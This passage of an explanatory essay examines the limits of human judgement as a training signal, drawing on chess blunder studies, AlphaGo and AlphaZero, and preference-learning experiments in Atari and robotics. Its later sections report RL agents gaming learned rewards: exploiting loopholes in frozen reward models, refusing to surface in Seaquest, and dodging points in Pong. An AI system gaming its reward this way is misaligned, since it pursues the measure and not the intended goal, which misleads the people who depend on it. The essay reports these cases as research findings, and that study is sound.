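Top players blunder less often than amateurs in every row, but a top player at β = 0.9 blunders about three times as often as an amateur at β = 0.3. The odds of a blunder (the chance of a blunder divided by the chance of a safe move) equal the ratio of blunders to safe moves available in the position, divided by c. Going from β = 0.3 to β = 0.9 raises that ratio from 3:7 to 9:1, which multiplies the odds by 21. Replacing the amateur with a top player raises c from 15 to 100, which divides the odds by only about 6.7. By the formula, a top player at β = 0.74 is about as likely to blunder as an amateur at β = 0.3.

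The recorded games show the same thing without the formula. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at β = 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at β = 0.3. Among amateurs rated 1200 to 1800, raising β by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than a rating 600 points higher reduced it. A player with a 600-point advantage has an expected score of about 0.97. The difference between 15 and 100 isn't all due to skill, either. Many of the amateur games allowed each player three minutes for the whole game, and tournament players usually have far longer.

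In the three-minute games, the blunder rate was nearly flat as long as a player had more than about ten seconds left, then rose sharply as the clock approached zero. Players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left at β = 0.4 blundered less often than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left at β = 0.8. Extra time helped stronger players more, and it helped everyone somewhat less in dangerous positions. Players who spent longer on a particular move blundered more often, even in the same position, which Anderson and colleagues take as a sign that those players did not know what to do. If raters behave similarly, a slow answer may mean that the label is less reliable.

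To compare the effects of difficulty, skill and time, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict blunders in a sample of 600,000 amateur decisions. Half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program was right 73% of the time using blunder potential alone, and 75% when it also used the number of ways the opponent could go wrong on the next move. Its accuracy was 55% using only the players' ratings and 53% using only the remaining time, and neither improved the prediction once the program had the measures of difficulty. Rating was a better predictor when players faced the same position, with 62% accuracy by itself in 25 positions that each had more than 500 blunders.

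This suggests that someone collecting human judgements could gain more by choosing easier questions than by hiring stronger players. But the hard questions may be the ones a learner needs answered.

### From choosing a move to rating one

These results concern moves that people chose during games, often in a few seconds. A rater comparing two moves can take longer and doesn't have to come up with either one. The formula can give a rough estimate of how accurate such a rater might be. It is the Bradley-Terry model extended to more than two options, with the same reward for every safe move and a lower reward for every blunder. The difference between the two rewards is the natural logarithm of c, which is 2.7 for the amateurs and 4.6 for the top players. If a rater compares one safe move with one blunder, β is 0.5, so the amateur would be wrong about 6% of the time and the top player about 1%.

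Those figures are probably too optimistic for a learner that already plays well. Most of the blunders in the formula are obvious, such as leaving an attacked rook undefended. A strong learner rarely makes those, so the rater would mostly see blunders that look like good moves, and the effective c would be lower.

The formula uses a value of c averaged over positions. Because that average is above 1, the formula predicts that enough votes will always favour a safe move, but people may prefer the blunder in some positions. Anderson and colleagues found hints of this in positions that recurred thousands of times in the amateur games. In most, stronger players blundered less. In a few, skill made no difference, and in several the blunder rate rose with rating, so hiring better raters would make the labels worse there. In the examples they showed, the player to move had a forced win and could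 do no worse than draw, so it is hard to see the blunder as a clever gamble. They did not explain the pattern, but a rule of thumb that stronger players have learned and weaker players haven't would produce it.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a quiz on two internet chess forums, which comes closer to rating. Each question showed two positions, with the players' ratings and the time left, and asked in which of them White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the prediction program. The participants apparently did not see the moves, so they were predicting mistakes rather than judging them. The program also had an advantage because its measure of blunder potential came from the tablebase. Still, it relied almost entirely on one number and outperformed people who had a good deal of chess knowledge and no opponent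 waiting.

### Endgame theory

Endgame theory is a better test of what people can do with plenty of time, because analysts can spend years on a single position. In 1851, Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by setting up a particular defensive formation. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take 78 moves. Chess players also thought that a queen and bishop against two rooks was a draw, until tablebases proved it was a win for the queen and bishop. This invalidated nearly all the composed problems that relied on its being a draw.

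Lichess gives more recent examples from games between elite players. In the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, Black had only one move that kept the draw, and analysts needed about thirty years to establish this convincingly. In a 2000 game between Leko and Beliavsky, Black had a bishop of the colour that normally draws such endings, but White could have won this one. In a 2012 game between Carlsen and Aronian, both players and a commentator missed things in an ending that White was winning. Lichess chose these games to show off its tablebase, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

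Expert mistakes of this kind can be systematic, because anyone who learned the 1851 verdict from a book would have called two bishops against a knight a draw.

The same ending also shows that a tablebase's exact answer can be wrong under the ordinary rules. Some of the wins with two bishops need more than fifty moves without a capture, so the defender can claim a draw. In 1988 FIDE allowed 75 moves for this ending and several others because of what tablebases had found, but it went back to fifty in 1992. A competitor who calls such a position a draw is right under the fifty-move rule, but would be marked wrong if checked against a tablebase that ignores it.

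### Talking it over

Raters usually work alone, but Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) tested whether discussion helps in *DELICHESS*. They recruited people online, screened them for basic chess competence, and gave each group of two to five people three puzzles. For each puzzle, participants chose among five moves on their own, discussed the position by text chat, and then chose again. The 107 groups held 321 discussions.

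Choosing from a short list is close to what a rater does, although here the correct answers came from Stockfish, not a tablebase. One score gave 1 for the best of the five moves, 1/2 for the second best, 1/3 for the third, and so on. Participants averaged 0.473 before discussion and 0.552 after. Random picks would average about 0.457, so participants barely beat guessing before discussion. Zhu and colleagues picked the incorrect moves for the list partly by how often people play them, which makes the test harder than one with random moves. The test may therefore resemble what raters face when a learner offers them only plausible moves.

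Scores rose on average, but results varied widely, with gains in 157 discussions, losses in 114 and no change in 50. In 52 discussions, only a minority had the best move at the start and it became the group's most common answer. In 11, the group settled on the best move although nobody had chosen it at first. In 60, at least one person began with the best move but the group ended up favouring another. Those losses were more frequent than the recoveries but smaller, averaging 0.17 points compared with a gain of 0.41.

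Groups gained more when the quality of their members' first answers varied more, but their gains were not associated with how much the members' chosen moves varied. Growing agreement was also a poor sign of a correct answer. Among groups whose answers became more concentrated, 143 improved and 102 got worse. The gains were largest in tactical puzzles and smallest in endgames, where on this measure they could easily have been due to chance.

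These results come from players of modest strength and don't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of a second look at the puzzle. But they suggest that discussion can save a correct answer that would lose a vote. If only one rater in five has found the winning move, that rater can show the others the winning line, though the others can also persuade that rater to give up the correct answer.

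### When people disagree with the engine

Tablebases cover only endgames, so elsewhere researchers usually treat the engine as correct. Engines measure advantages in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. In *Hallucinations on the Board*, a study of chess commentary written by language models, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) convert centipawns into a chance of winning with a formula from Lichess, because the same loss matters more in some positions than in others. Going from level to one pawn behind lowers the chance of winning by 9 percentage points, while going from eight pawns ahead to seven lowers it by 2.

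A move that loses between 10 and 20 points, or roughly 1.1 to 2.3 pawns from a level position, counts as an "inaccuracy". Hebbar and colleagues excluded these moves when they tested whether commentary could distinguish good moves from bad, which removed 60 of their 325 positions. Their reason was that human annotators routinely disagree with the engine about such moves, "often for sound practical reasons", but they did not measure how often or list the reasons.

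Elsewhere, when they assembled expert notes to serve as a reference, they discarded any that contradicted the engine, so the remaining notes cannot reveal cases where an expert had a valid reason to disagree with it. People also do not always agree with each other, even when they can see the engine's analysis. Four players with online ratings of 1800 to 2200 checked 50 claims from the commentaries, and pairs of them agreed on between 73% and 91% of the claims.

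In 100 games from the 2023 World Rapid Championship, about 64% of positions were within one pawn of equality, according to *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025). By the paper's computed measure of difficulty, these positions are also the hardest for experts, probably because so many moves are playable.

A position that an engine scores as equal can still be easier for one side to play. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026) examined about 9 million Lichess games that passed through 1,661 opening positions, each scored by Stockfish 18 as within a tenth of a pawn of equality. After adjusting for the players' ratings, some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about two percentage points of White's score. To check that these differences were not noise, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and measured each position separately in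 both. Results in one group predicted results in the other, and the pattern also held in games played eight months later.

In 71 positions, both groups showed an imbalance of at least five points in the same direction. An imbalance of five points is worth about 50 rating points. Some of the positions were full of traps, but others were quiet. The player on the worse side also thought for longer before moving.

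Park's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and most of the games were fast. It also can't establish that the positions themselves cause the imbalance, because players choose their openings and the side that does better may have more people who have studied that line. Park has planned an experiment that assigns players to positions at random. In the meantime, a rater who says they would rather play Black in a position the engine scores as level may be right about games between people.

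Tablebases also don't measure how likely the opponent is to make a mistake. Suppose two moves both keep a draw, but the opponent goes wrong and loses 30% of the time after the first and 5% of the time after the second. If all the other games are drawn, the first move is worth 0.65 points on average and the second 0.525, but a tablebase gives them the same value. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that choosing the second move could count as a milder kind of blunder.

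A player can even score more on average by giving up a theoretical win. If a winning line needs 60 exact moves, and a player manages them in one game out of five and draws the rest, the line is worth 0.6 points. The drawing move with the 30% trap is worth more, although it is a blunder by the tablebase definition.

When a rater prefers a move that is worse according to the exact answer, whether the rater is wrong depends on what they were claiming. Calling a won position a draw is a mistake. But saying that a move gives better chances is a prediction about games between people, which one can check by collecting such games and counting the results, much as Park did. A preference that also fails this check is an error by either standard.

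The right training standard for a learner depends on whom it will play. A trap is worth nothing against a perfect opponent. In self-play, a trap earns a reward only if it fools a copy of the learner, and what confuses the learner may not confuse a person. If the program will coach club players instead, advising them to try for a win that needs 60 exact moves may be a mistake.

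## Go and chess programs trained with and without human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. No computer can search every continuation to the end, and no tablebase covers the full-sized game, so researchers compare Go programs by having them play each other. DeepMind built some programs that learned from human games and one that did not, and their results are the best-known evidence that learning from people can hold a program back.

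### How AlphaGo used human games

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the first AlphaGo in stages. They first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from games people played online on the KGS Go Server. The network took in a position and gave a probability for every legal move, and training raised the probability of the move the human had played. On new positions, the network's top choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

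This network learned what people play, whether or not it wins. To change that, Silver and colleagues made a copy and had it play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. For each move, training adjusted the network's weights like this:

change in weights ∝ z × (gradient of log p(move | position))

Here z is the game's result for the player who made the move. Training makes all of the winner's moves more likely, including blunders, and all of the loser's moves less likely, including the best ones. These errors average out over many games.

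The copy won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from, a lead of about 240 Elo points. The two networks had the same structure, so the gain came from the extra training on game results. The copy also won 85% of its games, without looking ahead, against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games before each move. The best earlier network trained only on human games had won 11% against Pachi.

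AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. Silver and colleagues first trained one on the results of the KGS games, but it memorised those games instead of learning to judge positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on others. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a long game provides little more information about winning than a single position does. There were therefore too few human games to teach the network this skill, however well people played. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. The error fell to 0.234 on new positions and was almost the same on the training positions.

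During a match, AlphaGo combined its networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one line at a time. At each step, the search followed the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus. The bonus was larger for moves to which the policy network assigned a higher probability, and it shrank as the search revisited them. When a line reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a game that a much faster, cruder network played to the end. It then updated the average for every move along the line. After thousands of lines, it played the move it had visited most.

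For the bonus, which helped decide which moves to examine, the network trained on human moves worked better than the stronger self-play copy. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the copy had learned to focus on a single best one. The value network, which estimated how good those moves were, did better when trained on the results of games between copies of the stronger network.

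In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In a separate informal game, Fan Hui answered one of AlphaGo's moves differently from how the program had predicted. In his commentary afterwards, he preferred the predicted reply. This is a single example, from one move, of a player's judgement being better than his play.

### Move 37

A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, pressing down on one of Lee's. Players traditionally avoided this kind of move because it lets the opponent take too much territory along the side.

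Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, called the move very strange, and his fellow commentator thought it was a mistake. Fan Hui, also watching, said he had never seen a human play it, and soon called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. David Silver later said that AlphaGo's network had estimated the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000.

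The search can still reach a move that the network thinks people would almost never play. In the formula that AlphaGo used, the bonus for a move is:

k × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

In the formula for a move's bonus, P is the probability that the network gives the move, and k is a constant. After a total of a million visits, a move with P = 0.0001 that the search has never tried has a bonus of 0.1k, while a move with P = 0.3 that has received half of the visits has a bonus of 0.0006k. The search will therefore try the unlikely move eventually, unless the other move's average value is much higher. After that, the values of the positions the unlikely move leads to matter more than how rarely people play it.

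A rater scoring move 37 immediately might well have marked it down, as the commentators did. But AlphaGo's win is weak evidence that it was the best move, because the program also won three games without it. The low probability that AlphaGo's network gave the move doesn't show whether it was brilliant or silly either. Lee won the fourth game after playing a move that the network had also given an extremely low probability, and that AlphaGo misjudged and answered badly.

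### How AlphaGo Zero learned from results alone

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), used no human games. Its single network received the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it was. It produced a probability for each of 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) and an estimate of the outcome, from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). The network's weights started at random, so at first both outputs were meaningless.

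The search worked much as in the first AlphaGo, but without playing quick games to the end. Suppose the search has made 100 visits from a position and k is 1. Move A has a probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.05, 3 visits and an average value of 0.12.

- Move A scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81 = 0.16.
- Move B scores 0.12 + 0.05 × 10/4 = 0.25.

The search therefore follows B next. If B leads to a position valued at −0.5, its average falls to −0.04 and the search returns to A.

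After the search, the share of visits that each move received gives a new set of probabilities, π. Here A has 0.80, while the network gave it 0.50. The search has looked ahead, so π usually favours better moves than p does, and it provides a target for the network's next round of training. The other target is z, the result of the game, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. The *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) textbook goes through the full procedure, in which training reduces the following loss:

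loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(m) log p(m) + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. If v was 0.10, the penalty is 0.81 after a win and 1.21 after a loss. The second term, summed over all moves m, shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's, so the network's probability for A would rise from 0.50 towards 0.80. The last term discourages large weights, θ, to keep the network from fitting chance patterns in the data.

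A better network improves the next search, which provides better training targets. Training on game results keeps this loop tied to winning, because if the network overrates a type of position, the program loses games from it and the estimate falls. People supplied the rules and designed the network and training method, but they did not judge any moves.

In each round, DeepMind generated 25,000 games, then played 400 games between the new network and the current one. The new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55%, or 220 games. The margin was needed because two equal networks would rarely split 400 games exactly in half. An equally strong new network would still reach 220 wins about 3% of the time, so comparing two similar players takes hundreds of games even when each game's result is exact. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), strength rose smoothly despite this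 noise, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier work had reported.

### Two networks, one search

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It had passed that version's rating after 36 hours, whereas the older program had trained for several months. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

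The match alone cannot establish this, because the programs differed in other ways. AlphaGo Zero had one network instead of two, and its newer design included connections that skip layers. *Neural Networks for Chess* attributes much of the improvement to this design. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master, a stronger version of AlphaGo that had also started from human games, by 89 games to 11, but after 40 days of training and with a larger network.

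DeepMind also ran a more controlled comparison. It trained a network with a similar design on expert games from KGS, and gave both networks the same search. These are the approximate results that *Neural Networks for Chess* reports:

| Test | Trained on expert games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | Ahead at first; levelled off near 3,500 Elo | Ahead after about 20 hours; passed 4,000 Elo |
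| Predicting who won professional games | Better at first | Better after about 15 hours |
| Predicting the expert's move | Better throughout | Worse throughout |

A gap of 500 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of about 0.95. One network predicted experts' moves less accurately than the other, but it more accurately predicted who would win their games. It had learned more about what makes a position good, and experts often don't choose the moves that lead to good positions.

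The network trained on expert games became stronger than the people it copied. Its rating was about 3,500, well above the 3,144 that DeepMind gave the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. Search let it examine far more lines of play than people could, and it avoided many of the mistakes they would have made.

The comparison also mixes two differences, because the networks had different training data as well as different targets. One learned from a fixed collection of human games, while the other kept producing new ones. A self-play program reaches the positions that its own mistakes lead to and learns from how they turn out. A network trained on expert games may never encounter those positions, because experts avoid them. Some of the 500-point gap could therefore come from the new games rather than from poor human moves, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

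### The same method in chess

DeepMind then adapted the method to other games in AlphaZero. Chess has draws, so AlphaZero's value output estimates the average result instead of the chance of winning. AlphaZero also updates a single network continuously and skips the 400-game test. Its chess training took 9 hours and 44 million games, with 800 simulations for each move.

In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Some critics later objected to the match conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* explains that people had written Stockfish's scoring formula, though automatic tuning helped to set its weights. Such programs had played far better than any person for years, because search corrects many of the errors in a rough judgement.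 AlphaZero learned something better, but even if its win is taken at face value, people's ideas about king safety and pawn structure were good enough to support superhuman play.

AlphaZero's training also confirmed much of human opinion. It discovered each of the 12 most popular human chess openings by itself and played them often. In Go, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones after three hours of training, like a human beginner, and used standard ideas about territory after 19 hours. After 47 hours, its most common corner sequence was one that professionals also play, but it later came to prefer a new variation. A traditionally taught rater would have judged much of its progress correctly, and would probably have made most of their mistakes near the end.

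AlphaZero's advantage over people depends on how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimates that a Go program of this type with 800 simulations per move plays somewhere between the level of the top 300 humans and slightly above the best. Increasing the search to 16,000 simulations adds about 1,040 Elo points with the same network. This is consistent with the premise that people lose to machines partly because they can examine fewer lines. Unusual strategies can beat very strong Go programs, however, so superhuman strength on average doesn't guarantee sound judgement everywhere.

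### Predicting people and playing well

In the first AlphaGo's networks trained on human games, small gains in predicting human moves brought large gains in playing strength. Imitation helps a learner that plays worse than the people it copies. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured how closely chess engines match people at different skill levels. It used nine sets of about 500,000 positions from Lichess games, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and checked whether each engine would have chosen the human's move.

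Versions of Stockfish with different search depths matched the human player's move 33% to 41% of the time. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched it up to 46% of the time. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained the same kind of network on human games to predict the next human move, and their program, Maia, reached 52.9%. They trained each version of Maia on 12 million games by players of similar strength, and noted that Leela can go from random moves to a superhuman level in the same number of self-play games. The programs differ because training rewarded Maia for predicting a club player's move even when it was a mistake, but rewarded Leela only for winning.

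Search makes a chess engine much stronger, but adding a small amount of it to Maia made Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves. When Maia looked ahead, it avoided errors that the human players had made.

Many positions have several good moves, and strong players can choose different ones, so a low match rate does not by itself mean that people choose badly. The deepest Stockfish in the study agreed with the strongest Leela on only 47% of moves, about as often as that Leela agreed with people. Weakening an engine doesn't make its play more human. The strongest versions of Stockfish predicted the moves of players at almost every level better than the weaker versions did. Agreement with a person's move is therefore a poor measure of quality, and a rater who marked down every move they wouldn't have played would reject many good ones.

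### Moves are not ratings

After AlphaGo Zero's success, the computer scientist Satinder Singh wrote that systems based on reinforcement learning "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise", in an article quoted by Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). In these experiments, human expertise meant records of human moves, so the experiments compared learning by imitation with learning from game results. They did not test whether human ratings make a good reward, because DeepMind did not train a player on a reward model fitted to people's ratings of its programs' moves.

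Training on human ratings might produce a stronger program than imitating human moves, because people can recognise good moves that they did not play, as Fan Hui did in his commentary. It might also produce a weaker one. A network that copies the most common human move avoids many blunders, because different players make different ones. But if raters consistently overvalue showy attacks, a program trained on their ratings would attack at every opportunity, while one trained to imitate people would attack about as often as they do. The results from AlphaGo Zero don't show which effect would be larger.

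Some older programs came closer to learning from human preferences. Kaneko and Hoki fitted about a million weights in a shogi program's scoring formula so that its search would select the moves experts had chosen. This treats each expert move as preferred over the alternatives. The program then searches for positions with a high score. The method resembles reward modelling, but the preferences come from what experts played, so it cannot learn from a good move that they would have recognised but never found. Related work by Hoki and Kaneko formed part of Bonanza, which won the world computer shogi championship in 2013.

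DeepChess, a chess program from 2016, used comparisons more directly. Its network learned to choose the better of two positions, just as a rater chooses the better of two clips, but the labels came from game results instead of opinions. The training data came from expert games, with draws removed so that every game had a winner. The program reached a strong grandmaster level.

### Players who learn from the programs

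The limit on a rater's judgement can rise if people learn what the programs discovered. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. It used a superhuman program to estimate how each move changed the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice. Players' decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Moves that had not occurred in earlier games also became more common, and became associated with better decisions.

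This is a historical comparison, so other changes in professional Go could account for part of the improvement. Using a program to score moves also favours players who study with programs. If a player copies one program's style of play, another program with a similar style will score the moves highly, even where both programs are wrong. But these programs play so much better than people that most of the change probably reflects real progress.

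Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested more directly whether people can learn from a chess program. They developed a method for extracting concepts from AlphaZero's network, looking for ones that went beyond existing human knowledge but that people could still learn. They represented each concept with example positions and showed these to four top grandmasters, who all improved at solving the positions. Four people are too few to estimate how much a typical expert would gain, and solving selected positions is easier than noticing during a game that a concept applies. Still, the result is evidence that people can understand some of what AlphaZero learned.

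Human raters would struggle to learn quickly enough to guide a program during its training. AlphaZero went from random play to outperforming Stockfish at chess in four hours, and raters would have had to learn each new idea as it emerged.

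## The same learner trained on human labels and on a programmed score

Unlike the AlphaGo experiments, some experiments on video games and simulated robots have included a learner trained on people's ratings. A program computes a score for these tasks, so researchers can hide the score from the learner, train it on raters' choices, and then use the score to measure how well it learned.

### Human labels and computed labels

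Christiano and colleagues trained the same learning algorithm on seven Atari games with three kinds of reward. One learner received the game's score. Another received the output of a reward model fitted to contractors' choices between pairs of clips. The third also received a reward model's output, but a program made the choices by picking the clip with the higher point total. Researchers call these computed choices synthetic labels.

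The computed labels always agree with the score. If a learner does worse with them than with the score itself, the drop in performance must come from the comparisons, which cover less than 1% of the play and show only which clip was better. If it does even worse with contractors' labels, the further drop comes from using people.

Contractors played each game for five minutes, read a line about what counts as good play, and then compared 5,500 pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. Their instructions were to pick the clip in which better things happened and to judge only what they saw. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score because the learner could otherwise have read its reward from it.

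With computed labels, the learner matched or nearly matched the score-trained learner in Pong and BeamRider after only 3,300 comparisons, and it eventually came close in Seaquest and Qbert. In Breakout and Space Invaders it improved a lot but never caught up, even though no human judgement was involved.

Contractors' labels usually performed as well as the same number of computed labels or slightly worse. Often, 5,500 contractor labels performed about as well as 3,300 computed ones. Christiano and colleagues suggest that contractors made mistakes and disagreed with each other. The contractors also worked at uneven rates, which may have left too many labels on similar stretches of play, though that has more to do with scheduling than with judgement.

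Qbert was the clear failure. The player hops between blocks to change their colour while avoiding enemies and the edge. With contractors' labels, the learner never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues think short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate. The computed labels came from clips of the same length, but counting points doesn't require understanding what is going on.

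In Enduro, a driving game in which the player scores by passing other cars, the learner did better when trained on contractors' labels than on the score. It explored by acting partly at random, and random driving seldom gets past another car, so it learned very little from the score. Contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing, which gave the learner partial credit for getting closer. Researchers call this reward shaping.

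Each result with contractors comes from a single run, while results for the other conditions are averages of three runs. The failure in Qbert and the success in Enduro both have plausible explanations, but luck could account for part of either.

The same team also tested eight simulated robotics tasks, where 700 labels from people were typically only slightly less effective than 700 computed ones. With 1,400 computed labels, the learner did slightly better than with the real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the reward model gives credit to whatever usually comes before a high reward, so the learner gets useful feedback sooner.

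On a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, training on human labels worked clearly better than training on labels computed from the programmed reward. This was partly due to the instructions, which asked raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The programmed reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes such cases as people shaping the reward better than a programmer did. The team spent two hours writing a reward for the backflip by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one trained on under an hour of human comparisons. The post also says that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about what looks correct. When the robot hand only seemed to grasp its object, the team added thick white lines to the picture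 to help evaluators judge depth.

### When partial credit goes wrong

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a similar comparison in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, using nine games, a different learning algorithm and up to 6,800 labels. In most conditions, the learner imitated demonstrations recorded by an expert game tester before it trained on the labels.

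The trained agents reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro without receiving the games' scores as a reward. This shows that a learner trained only on comparisons can outperform humans, but the human standard in Pong was low, since the game tester lost more points than they won. Most of the runs also used computed labels rather than human ones. In Seaquest, the tester averaged about 74,000 points and the agent about 500.

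The comparisons explain only part of the shortfall in Seaquest, because the same algorithm reached just 12,400 points when it trained on the real score. In seven of the nine games, though, it did better with the score than with computed labels. One likely reason is that a comparison shows which clip is better but not by how much. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label against one worth 11 as against one worth 100. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, the agent never learned to surface. Ibarz and colleagues had hidden the end of each game from the learner and put a small penalty in its place, but the agent gained more from the extra shooting time underwater than it lost to the penalty. The labels also didn't show how much more it is worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface than to keep shooting.

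In most games, the learner did about as well with contractors' labels as with computed labels. It did better with contractors' labels only in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The learner sometimes benefited from missing the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game where points are rare, contractors marked down clips in which the character died. The game itself has no penalty for dying, and the learner became passive.

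The contractors' habit of rewarding progress had helped in Enduro a year earlier, but in the new experiments it produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the learner repeats some promising-looking behaviour and gets nowhere. The new algorithm no longer needed the contractors' help in Enduro. It scored about 1,600 points with computed labels and no demonstrations, while the 2017 algorithm had scored about 0 with computed labels. The contractors' advantage in 2017 was therefore due in large part to how poorly that year's algorithm explored.

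Plain labelling mistakes mattered less. Contractors mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the computed labels at similar rates, performance fell only slightly in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where it fell significantly. This fits the theory that random errors largely cancel out, unlike a shared preference for hitting the ball.

Reward models can also fail without any human error. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them, and used them to train new learners from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new learners found loopholes, and the predicted reward rose while the game's score collapsed. A program apparently supplied the labels for these reward models. Christiano and colleagues had earlier seen a similar failure in Pong when they collected all the labels at the start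 of training. Their learner sometimes avoided losing points without trying to win any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

If labelling continues during training, raters see a new trick once the learner starts using it often, and they can rate it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen, meaning it was no longer updated with new labels. This correction only works if raters recognise the trick, which is easy when a Pong player avoids scoring.

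### Fifty raters for each comparison

With only a few contractors, it is hard to tell individual carelessness from mistakes that most people share. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, asked 50 people about every pair of clips and used the majority answer as the label. Their learner controlled a simulated walker that had to stand, walk or run. It received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, and the researchers ran each condition ten times, with a different random seed each time.

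The results are normalised returns, meaning a policy's return divided by that of a policy trained for the same length of time on the task's own reward. A value of 1 means the two policies earned equal returns.

| Task | After the first round: human labels | After the first round: computed labels | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: computed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
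| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The first-round comparison is cleaner because people and the program judged the same clips of mostly unstructured movement. People's labels led to better policies on all three tasks. People could call a tie, while the program always chose one clip, however small the difference. Metcalf and colleagues think the weaker preferences helped. When labels strongly favour one kind of unstructured movement over another, the learner may pick up a distinction that doesn't matter.

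Learners trained on the two kinds of label then performed almost identically until the tenth and last round, after which those trained on people's labels fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. If both clips show a competent walk, one may be only slightly better than the other.

Another possible cause is that people's labels left more gaps in the reward model than computed labels did. Feedback stopped after 190,000 steps but training continued to 500,000, so every learner spent most of its training on a frozen reward model, the condition in which Ibarz and colleagues saw learners exploit loopholes. The reward models fitted to computed labels held up much better during that period. A few more rounds of human feedback might have filled the gaps.

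Agreement among raters rose during training, with Fleiss' kappa going from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The performance gap opened when agreement was highest. Taking the majority vote of 50 raters should already have removed most of the random error, so the remaining error was probably shared among the raters.

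Agreement was not a good filter either. Metcalf and colleagues trained policies on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement. Compared with policies trained on 100 random pairs, these did worse at standing (0.55 against 0.66), much worse at walking (0.56 against 0.87) and only slightly better at running. The pairs with the least agreement gave the worst results on all three tasks.

An important objection to the last-round result is that the same function produced both the computed labels and the final scores. Labels from a rater with a slightly different idea of good standing would therefore lead to a lower score, however carefully the rater watched. The gap was largest for standing, where people's labels also matched the computed ones least often during training. I doubt that standing is harder to see than running, so I suspect the raters' idea of good standing differed from what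 the function rewarded.

The walking task is a clearer example. The policy trained on people's labels ran instead of walking, with both feet off the ground at once. Metcalf and colleagues had reused the 2017 instructions for walking, which prioritised moving to the right, then the height of the robot's centre. A rater following those instructions had no reason to mark down a run. Asking new raters to compare the finished policies would help show whether the original raters judged poorly or had a different goal in mind.

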